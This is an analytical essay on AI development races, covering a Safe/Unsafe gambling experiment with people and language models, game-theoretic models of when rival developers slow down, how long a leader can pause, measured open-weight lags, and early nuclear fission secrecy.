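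The company that was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied companies shared it. But a winner could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Even with a maximum of 90 percent, the temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. Against an opponent that always chose Safe, a company that also chose Safe in all nine rounds would earn 59. If it chose Unsafe just once, it would win outright and could expect to earn about 99.

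Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that people responded to their opponents. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

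The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each step ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

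The rules may also explain part of the pattern, because only winners could lose their earnings. A player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the higher payment at little risk. An Unsafe choice also never harmed anyone else, so the experiment shows how people gamble with their own money in a race, but not whether they would endanger others to win.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) reports a version of the experiment with language models as the players. It compares 60 runs from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Play also varied much less within most models than among people.

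In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano with no instructions about its character chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When its instructions described a company executive with a strong taste for risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Adding players had no consistent effect.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Its choices also shifted when the researchers told a different story about the same game or replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with arbitrary letters. Pham and colleagues say their results are exploratory and apply only to the models and prompts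 they tested, so the models' choices are poor evidence of how the people who run AI companies would behave.

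## Whether rivals slow down when one developer does

Rivals that care only about profit may still slow down when a developer does, because a disaster would ruin them too. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 differ on how much rivals would slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms that watch each other can both hold back permanently without an agreement. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that when one of three companies almost stops its research, the other two slow down only partially.

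### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety knowledge is a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1, regardless of what the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face the same risk of disaster, which can grow with the firm's distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing means moving at speed 1. When both firms are at the threshold, they can instead pace, which means moving at speed g to stay on it.

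Whether rivals also slow down depends on how much firms gain from their own progress, how much they lose from a rival's, and how dangerous the race is.

- α is the gain from a firm's own progress. If α is 2, an advance of 0.01 in its capability raises its profit by about 2 percent.
- β is the loss from a rival's progress. If β is 1, the same advance by the rival lowers the firm's profit by about 1 percent. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.
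- The effective hazard expresses the danger of a race as one number. The actual hazard may rise as the firms leave the threshold behind. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to them.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only race |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either race or pace |
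| Above (1 − g)α | Only pace |

The lower limit comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing firms progress faster by 1 − g. Each gains α per unit of its own extra progress and loses β per unit of its rival's, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms do better when both race, and neither has a reason to hold back.

The upper limit applies to a leader whose rival never slows down. The rival's progress hurts the leader whatever the leader does, so the leader loses the full (1 − g)α by slowing to speed g. If the hazard exceeds even that loss, the leader gains by slowing down alone for a while, and a permanent race can't be an equilibrium.

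### When slowing alone doesn't pay

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The hazard falls between the two limits, which are 0.5 and 1, so the firms may either race or pace. The discount rate is 3 per arbitrary unit of time. For every unit of profit they were earning at the start, two level firms that pace from the threshold each get 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5), or 0.40. Both would prefer this to racing, which gives them each 1 ÷ (3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.34, and makes a disaster certain eventually.

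Now suppose one firm is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader slows to speed 1/2 while the rival keeps racing, so they draw level after 0.2 units of time. If both then race, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, because the short period of safety doesn't make up for the lost lead. But if the rival starts pacing once they are level, the same slowdown is worth 0.370. The leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to do so later.

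Even in the pacing equilibrium, the rival goes at full speed until it catches up, and only then slows to match the leader's pace. A real company that slowed down might see no response for months, and it would have lost its lead by the time it found out whether its restraint had worked.

Restraint also becomes harder if firms wait too long. When capability is far enough above the threshold, even firms that are level with each other keep racing, because slowing down would mean giving up growth and living with the danger for too long while safety caught up.

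Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the limits would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. The race would also be less dangerous, which weakens the reason to pace, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the change favours pacing overall because firms that pace can move almost as fast as firms that race. In the race between states, by contrast, a safer technology led both to deploy it sooner because they had less reason to wait.

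### Progress that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see the other's progress as it happens. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep a new model private for a time L before they deploy it. If one firm stops pacing and starts to race, its rival finds out only after time L. By then the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, and the rival can't close the gap because both have the same top speed.

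The firms never pace if the effective hazard is below the lower limit, however short the delay. If it is above the upper limit, they can pace however long the delay is. Between the two limits, they can pace only if the delay is short enough. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers in the example stay the same, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of 0.61 units of time. This is a little over half the average time that two racing firms would have before a disaster.

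A company that wants its rivals to slow down therefore has a reason to let outsiders see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having evaluators work inside companies, as METR has done. The evaluators would need to report how capable the models are without revealing how the company built them.

More transparency isn't always better, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop developing but can't restart. Once both have stopped, there is no further danger. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they never go past a level of technology at which either can stop and be sure the other will follow. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until there is a disaster.

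Trust matters as well, because a rival might be the kind of firm that never stops. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8 percent. The effect of transparency then depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive compared with the average time before a disaster in a race.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What rational firms can do |
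|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 times the average time to disaster | Stop together on an agreed date, though they may also race for ever |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 times | Only race |
| Less than about 0.56 times | Stop first and expect a rational rival to follow |

When distrust between firms is in the middle range, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has seen the other stop. If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, they lose less by waiting, so an agreement to stop together breaks down. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news arrives even faster. At this level of distrust, making a slow inspection scheme somewhat faster may do harm, unless it becomes fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first.

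The need for monitoring can also grow during a pause. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that computing power keeps growing while two countries hold back, so a country that secretly resumes development can advance faster and leave the other less time to respond.

### The cost of a month for one company

Gan's model of competing companies uses the same takeoff as before. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their compute to devote to capability research. A company that survives has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating any one rival to the prize by e^κ, or about 1.08. A catastrophe at any company destroys everything for all three.

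Suppose three companies are level in the race and one considers delaying by another month. Waiting longer for its earnings would cost it r, or 0.25 percent of what it expects to earn. The delay would also make it less likely to win the prize, which would cost it κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of companies and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three companies, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this second cost is 2.5 percent, and the total is 2.75 percent.

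In return, the company faces less danger. But if V is how much the hazard would fall when all three companies delayed by a month, one company's delay lowers it by only V/3, because the others carry on. The company therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent. Multiplying both sides by three gives the threshold from the first section, which Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

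Nr is 0.75 percent and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5 percent, which add up to about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, the hurdle is just r.

| Gan's scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
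| Three companies, if speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The companies hurry to win the prize, and they hurry much more because each neglects the danger that its own research poses to the others. The risk drops from 75 to 12 percent when speed no longer affects who wins the prize. It would also drop, to 33 percent, if the companies still competed for the prize but each took full account of that danger.

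Requiring more safety research doesn't slow the companies down. If each had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, all three would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk would be 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

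### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan next holds one company to a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best response. The table's last column gives the restrained company's chance of winning the prize, calculated from Gan's formulas.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one company restrained | Risk if all three used that share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved | Restrained company's chance of the prize |
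|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | 19% |

When one company almost stops its research, most of the fall in risk comes from its own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent instead of cutting to 35 percent, the risk would still have fallen from 75 percent to about 61 percent.

As a result, the company finishes the takeoff about four years after its rivals, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, because the rival is much more likely to survive and to win the prize.

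Rivals may also speed up in response. When one company drops back, the others have a better chance of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down. But with one fewer serious competitor, an extra month of head start raises a rival's chance of winning by more, which gives it a reason to speed up. Gan's condition implies that if one of N evenly matched companies slows down slightly, the others slow down if the prize is more than (N − 2)/(N − 1) of what the industry stands to gain, and speed up if it is less. With two companies, the rival always slows down. For the others to slow down, the prize has to exceed half of the total with three companies, two thirds with four and three quarters with five.

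Gan assumes the prize is exactly half, so three companies are on the boundary. This explains why the rivals ignore a small cut and respond only to a large one. It also means that whether rivals speed up or slow down after a small cut depends on a number nobody has measured.

UChicago Harris (2026) describes a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. If one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every company better off. But a credible commitment alone doesn't guarantee a large response. The restrained company in Gan's model also makes a firm commitment, and the prize and the number of competitors matter there as well.

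### If the danger is lower

The gap between a race and a common rule shrinks when the technology is less dangerous. If the race has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a company's hurdle is 1.7 percent, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a fall of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 when the technology is more dangerous.

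Gan works out how rivals respond to one company's restraint only for the 75 percent scenario. But in the 25 percent scenario, if one company nearly stopped and its two rivals ignored it, the risk would still fall by about a quarter, to about 18.5 percent.

The prize also matters less at lower levels of danger. When the risk is below about 12 percent, companies give more than half of their compute to capability research even without a prize for being early, because they are impatient and neglect others' losses. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. If the companies' managers hold similar views, reducing the prize might not slow the companies down at all.

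### Publishing every finding at once

Gan finds that companies would slow down as much as under a common rule if each of them immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. No company could then get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all three companies' models, so a company that sped up would no longer get the whole benefit while the others bore most of the danger. The hurdle for a month of delay would fall from 8.3 to 0.25 percent.

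If every company publishes everything at once, none has a head start, and part of the reason to race disappears. This is surprising because publication usually helps followers catch up, which a developer worried about careless rivals would normally want to avoid. A company that publishes alone gives its rivals its findings and gets nothing back. If the companies publish after a delay, each has a head start for that long, and part of the reason to race returns. They could also keep some of their research private.

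Gan's model also leaves out some drawbacks of publication. Foreign developers and criminals could read the published findings. Pooled research might also advance faster because companies wouldn't have to repeat each other's work, whereas Gan assumes that three companies sharing everything progress no faster than one would alone. Companies with the right incentives could offset the faster progress by doing less research, but a sudden change to full publication might speed them up before they adjusted.

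Showing inspectors how capable a model is, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend, has fewer of these drawbacks. It helps rivals decide whether to trust each other without helping them build the same model.

### How far to trust the two models

The models differ most in what companies can do after a rival slows down. In Gan's model, each company keeps the same research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't later reward a rival for slowing down or punish one for speeding up. Companies can react in these ways in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which makes pacing possible. Real companies can change their plans within months, so they may respond more strongly than those in Gan's model, especially if they can see each other's progress.

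However, Fudenberg and Koh show only that pacing can last. In the middle range of danger, racing can last too, and the model doesn't determine which will happen. The firms in the model also face an easier problem than AI companies do, because there are only two of them and both know exactly how dangerous the technology is and where the safety threshold is.

The models also differ on the benefit of slowing down alone. Gan assumes that each company adds to the total danger, so one company's restraint helps even if nobody follows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm affects the danger, so if a rival takes the lead and keeps racing, the developer's restraint only postpones it. Gan's assumption is more plausible if any company might lose control of its AI, and Fudenberg and Koh's if a disaster would happen when anybody first reached some dangerous capability.

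Gan's percentages illustrate the assumed takeoff and are not forecasts. The common rule is close to a complete halt, partly because the companies in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. A rule that people would accept might be closer to the one that adds at most 12 months, which still leaves a 47 percent risk.

### A developer that counts everyone's losses

Both models assume that companies want only profit. A safety-focused developer has more reason than such a company to slow down on its own. In Gan's model, a developer level with two rivals has a hurdle of 8.3 percent for another month of delay. That hurdle would fall to 2.75 percent if the developer counted its rivals' losses in a catastrophe as well as its own, and to about 0.6 percent if it also counted losses to outsiders ten times as large as one company's.

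In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down alone loses only 1.5 percent of its expected profit. The slowdown is worthwhile, even though the rival never stops racing, if a disaster would do outsiders damage equal to about a sixth of the leader's expected profit. This holds only if the developer discounts later harm as steeply as later profit. A developer that cares equally about earlier and later disasters gains nothing from delaying one, because the race that follows ends in disaster anyway.

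Neither model allows one company to be more careful than another, so both leave out a safety-focused developer's reason to stay ahead of rivals it thinks are careless.

A developer's concern for safety could also encourage a rival to exploit that concern. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's example with a constant hazard of 0.9, a rival that knows the developer will keep pacing whatever happens gets 0.417 by racing alone, compared with 0.40 if both pace. If the rival expects the developer to match its speed, it gets only 0.345 by racing and does better to pace. The developer's restraint therefore works best when it depends on what the rival does.

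In that model, even a safety-focused developer can credibly threaten to match a rival, because a second company at the front adds no danger. But if each company adds its own danger, as Gan assumes, matching the rival would put more people at risk, so the rival has good reason to doubt that the developer would do it.

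## How long a leader can wait and when it should do so

A developer that is well ahead can slow down even if its rivals do not. It can stop making its models more capable, use the time for safety work, and start again just before the nearest follower catches up. This uses up its lead, but the developer stays in front if it restarts in time. It can wait only as long as the follower takes to catch up, which may be much longer or shorter than the lead.

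### Lead and catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries going through an AI takeoff, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader through diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows, so it covers the last part mostly through its own slow research. It therefore takes 12 months to catch up, twice the length of the lead.

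A simpler version, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed, shows how the lead and the catch-up time are connected. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the follower has been keeping pace with the leader, then

lead = G ÷ (a + δG)

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ.

With almost no diffusion, the catch-up time equals the lead. If the follower has been getting four times as much progress from diffusion as from its own research, the catch-up time is twice the lead.

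Gan calculated the 81 percent from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The project judged that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. In the simpler version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. If diffusion is close to this important, a leader that slows down also slows its follower. The AI Futures Project makes this argument about China, whose companies would have weaker American models to train on and worse algorithms to steal if the United States slowed down.

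A stronger follower would catch up much sooner. The follower in Gan's main example does research 13 percent as fast as the leader would at the same capability and date, a speed the leader could match with 1.7 percent of its compute. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even without diffusion. It would take less than six months because it would have more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. An American company with an equally well-equipped rival six months behind may therefore have much less time to wait than a country whose rival mostly copies.

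### What the longest pause achieves

Gan then lets the leader stop its capability research once and move that compute into safety research, while the follower continues at full speed. The table shows when stopping gives the lowest risk, counting from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to start the pause | Month 0 | Month 14.8 |
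| Longest pause before the follower overtakes | 12.0 months | 11.9 months |
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 80% | 87% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the pause | 29% | 49% |

These results assume that the danger ends in both countries as soon as one completes the takeoff, for example because the winner can then defend everyone. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower completes its own takeoff, the pause in the 18-month case lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. But if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk with the pause is 47 percent. A leader that pauses therefore has a strong reason to share what it learns about safety, even with a rival it distrusts.

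The leader could also slow down instead of halting. In Gan's example, it can stay ahead indefinitely with as little as 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research, because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy. But going that slowly is riskier than going somewhat faster. When the leader puts 25 percent of its compute into safety research, the risk is 41 percent with 5 percent in capability research and 67 percent with 0.85 percent. Nearly all of that 67 percent comes from the follower, whose AI is dangerous for longer before the leader finishes.

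Better security gives the leader more time. If it halved the rate of diffusion by protecting its algorithms, it could pause for 15.2 months and bring the risk down to 18 percent. If the follower's own research slowed by a quarter, perhaps because of restrictions on its supply of chips, the leader could pause for 13.5 months, with a risk of 24 percent.

### How long leads are now

Most measurements of leads in AI compare closed models, which are available only through their developers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. The research group Epoch AI compares the two kinds of model on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure, and tracks the gap in particular fields in *Open-weight models*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier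 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute looked for older closed models that matched recent open ones on its cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

| Source | What it measures | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
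| Epoch AI, average from January 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The gap is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. Estimates from public tests, such as three months for Kimi, may therefore be too short. The gap also changes over time. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

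The top laboratories are closer to each other. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Claude model all scored 53, so on that test neither OpenAI nor Google had a lead over the other that it could use up by waiting.

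All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but a company may have a better model in private, as Anthropic did for at least six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. The comparisons also measure leads, while how long a leader can wait depends on how fast its followers would advance if it stopped.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research estimates how much time developers would have for safety work in four situations. Under a strong international agreement, they might have about ten years. If the American government made its companies' lead a priority, they might have one to three years. A leading company willing to spend its own lead might have one to nine months. If the company were unwilling, a few concerned employees would have almost no extra time and would have to rely on precautions that require few resources.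 Judging by the measured gaps, a company acting alone would be near the bottom of the one-to-nine-month range, if it has a lead at all.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, a leader should use its lead partly to obtain an agreement that gives everyone more time.

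### Why a pause delays the end by less than its length

A developer that pauses for a year finishes less than a year late if its stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's takeoff model, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. The developer has to do a fixed amount of research to complete the takeoff. In convenient units, a developer that works at full speed until month T has done 2^(T/12) − 1 units of research, which is 1.83 at 18 months.

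A pause during the first 12 months loses 2^(12/12) − 1 = 1 unit of that capacity. The developer has to make up the loss, so it finishes when 2^(T/12) − 1 equals 2.83, which is after 23.2 months, only 5.2 months late. Starting the same pause at month 12 delays the finish by 9.3 months, because the developer then has more compute to leave idle.

The same arithmetic explains why halving the share of compute in capability research stretches the takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months. Half the compute gives 71 percent of the speed, so with a fixed stock of chips the takeoff would take 25.5 months, rather than the 36 it would take if progress were proportional to compute. Growth in the stock shortens it further, to 22.1 months.

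This also helps explain why the best pause starts later in the 36-month takeoff. A 12-month pause at the beginning would delay the end of the takeoff by only two months, because the developer would have time to make up most of the lost ground. The best pause starts at month 14.8 and would delay the end by 4.4 months.

### Estimates for particular delays

The effect of a delay also depends heavily on which activity stops. The AI Futures Project has used its own forecasting model to estimate the effects of several measures. Lifland estimated the effects of training delays and waiting periods, and in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of a cap on compute.

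| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
| Limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI |

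The first row describes Anthropic's November 2026 delay. A six-week delay has such a small effect because the company's researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the training run starts late but from a better position. Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and each time it keeps the company from using its best model for research. The estimates assume that the company keeps the rule throughout the takeoff. For the 60-to-90-day wait, they also assume, generously, that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day wait causes a 37-day delay and a 60-day wait causes a 126-day delay. In both sets of estimates, a 14-day wait before using new models has a far larger effect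 than a six-week delay in training one.

The 15 percent cap has the largest effect because it is a severe cut. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research. They still think a year's delay would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up something more durable.

A training delay that barely slows a developer's progress also barely reduces its lead. If a six-week delay holds back the developer's capabilities by three days, it loses about three days of its lead, although it may have to sell an older model for several weeks. The delay may still be worthwhile if the developer needs those weeks to secure its systems before it has a more powerful model to protect, but it doesn't provide six extra weeks for safety research before dangerous AI arrives.

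annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a company should send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, the company could keep training from that version but otherwise use it only for safety testing. The proposal allows training to continue partly because a ban would lead companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and partly because it would create an algorithmic overhang, in which better methods pile up during the wait and make the next model a bigger jump.

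### Stored-up compute

The same worry applies to chips. If a developer stops capability research for a year while its compute quadruples, it can restart at twice its old speed. The AI Futures Project has warned that if countries agree to leave chips idle, AI could advance extremely fast when the agreement ends. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new level of capability when the models were becoming most dangerous.

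*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives two replies to the objection. One is that faster progress after a pause also shortens the time spent with each dangerous model. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the first model is fairly safe to keep running for a year and the developer then gets through the later levels faster. A pause that started after month 12.8 would raise the risk. This reply assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the step hazard per month. If that hazard rises faster, the objection may be right.

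A developer doesn't have to use all its stored-up compute for capability research. After a year's pause, it can advance at its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. If it also gave all its compute to safety research during the pause, the risk in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* would fall from 75 to 2 percent, but customers would get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. If it instead left most of the spare compute to customers after the pause, the risk would be 9 percent.

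Neither figure includes the effect of a rival. In Gan's two-country example, an eighth of the leader's compute is far more than it needs to stay ahead of a follower that mostly copies. But a rival with equal compute would pass it, and a leader that has used up its whole lead restarts level with the follower. Rivals in Harris and Vickers's races work hardest when they are level, so the leader may then find it very hard to keep its stored-up compute out of capability research, and it would be wiser to restart with some of its lead left.

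Stored-up compute also helps a follower that secretly resumes during a joint pause. In Gan's example, the follower would catch up in 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

### Spending the lead early or late

Most of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months, but that alone does not justify a leader saving its lead for the end, because what researchers learn in an early pause also protects people in those months. The case for waiting is stronger if better models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models stop applying to strong ones.

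*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves compute from capability research to safety research, then resumes at its original pace. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Fall in risk from pausing at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
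|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both possibilities are true, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points or so more than pausing early does. If neither is true, the same formulas give a developer that waits until month 9.2 a risk of about 24 percent instead of 15 percent. A developer that doesn't know which case it is in therefore has more to lose by waiting than by pausing early.

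Slowing down late in a race can raise the total risk if a rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a monthly limit on hazard and a rule that the leader may use only models at least 21 months old for its research. Both slow the leader mainly near the end and make its own AI safer. But if the follower keeps racing, the total risk rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the hazard limit and 87 percent under the model-age rule, because the follower can catch up while both countries have very dangerous models. The waiting periods that people now propose are much shorter, at 14 to 90 days, so they would probably do less harm of this kind.

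A lead may also shrink before anyone uses it. AISI's tests show how much a gap can narrow in about a year, and a theft of the leader's models could close one almost immediately. Early security work can gain a leader more time than it takes. If a six-week stop let a leader halve diffusion, the leader would lose at most six weeks and, in Gan's example, gain more than three months of possible pause.

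Lifland gives two further reasons to start early. A 14-day wait lets a company practise the technique before much depends on it. Pausing AI research as soon as possible would also show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a slowdown. If China were still determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would then have given up part of its lead for an offer that China refused, so the value of this signal depends on how likely China is to respond.

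A leader can pause too early. Long before AI can automate machine-learning engineering, safety researchers have only weaker models to study, and a developer has years to make up for a pause. The AI Futures Project also values time with capable models, because people can use them for safety research and to improve institutions.

Delaying a pause until the most dangerous stage requires very good timing. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, capability passes its halfway point at month 15.1, and from month 16.7 even a pause devoted to safety research adds more danger than it removes. A leader that waited until the second half to use its lead would have about seven weeks to recognise that it had passed the halfway point and pause.

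## Timing in the history of nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The people who built nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations had to decide what to publish, how fast to build and when to stop for safety. They often did not know even roughly how close their rivals were or how dangerous the technology was, although the models so far assume that developers do.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

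When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. If each fission releases enough neutrons, they split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was now in New York, feared that publishing the next results would help Germany build a bomb.

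In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard responded. Szilard knew that physicists published quickly to get credit for their discoveries, so under his plan they would still send papers to journals, which would record the submission date but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

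Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered open publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept a majority decision. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington supported the plan to withhold results. The American government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), lists Fermi among the people behind the attempt, which makes him sound much keener than he was.

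Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to keep its fission research secret. Szilard had written to Joliot in February 1939, promising a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. A letter from Fermi two days later didn't mention the subject, and no cable came for weeks. In March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. When the proposal arrived at the end of that month, they doubted that everyone would keep to it. They worried that someone else would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for reactor research. They also expected privately circulated manuscripts to leak to Germany. A mistaken press release had led them to believe that Americans had already announced the main result.

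On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, though the true figure is about 2.5. Weart finds that this paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Only the groups in Paris and New York were doing such experiments, so an agreement between the two laboratories might have delayed the news by months. Columbia could achieve almost nothing by holding back alone, and it published too once the French refused to wait.

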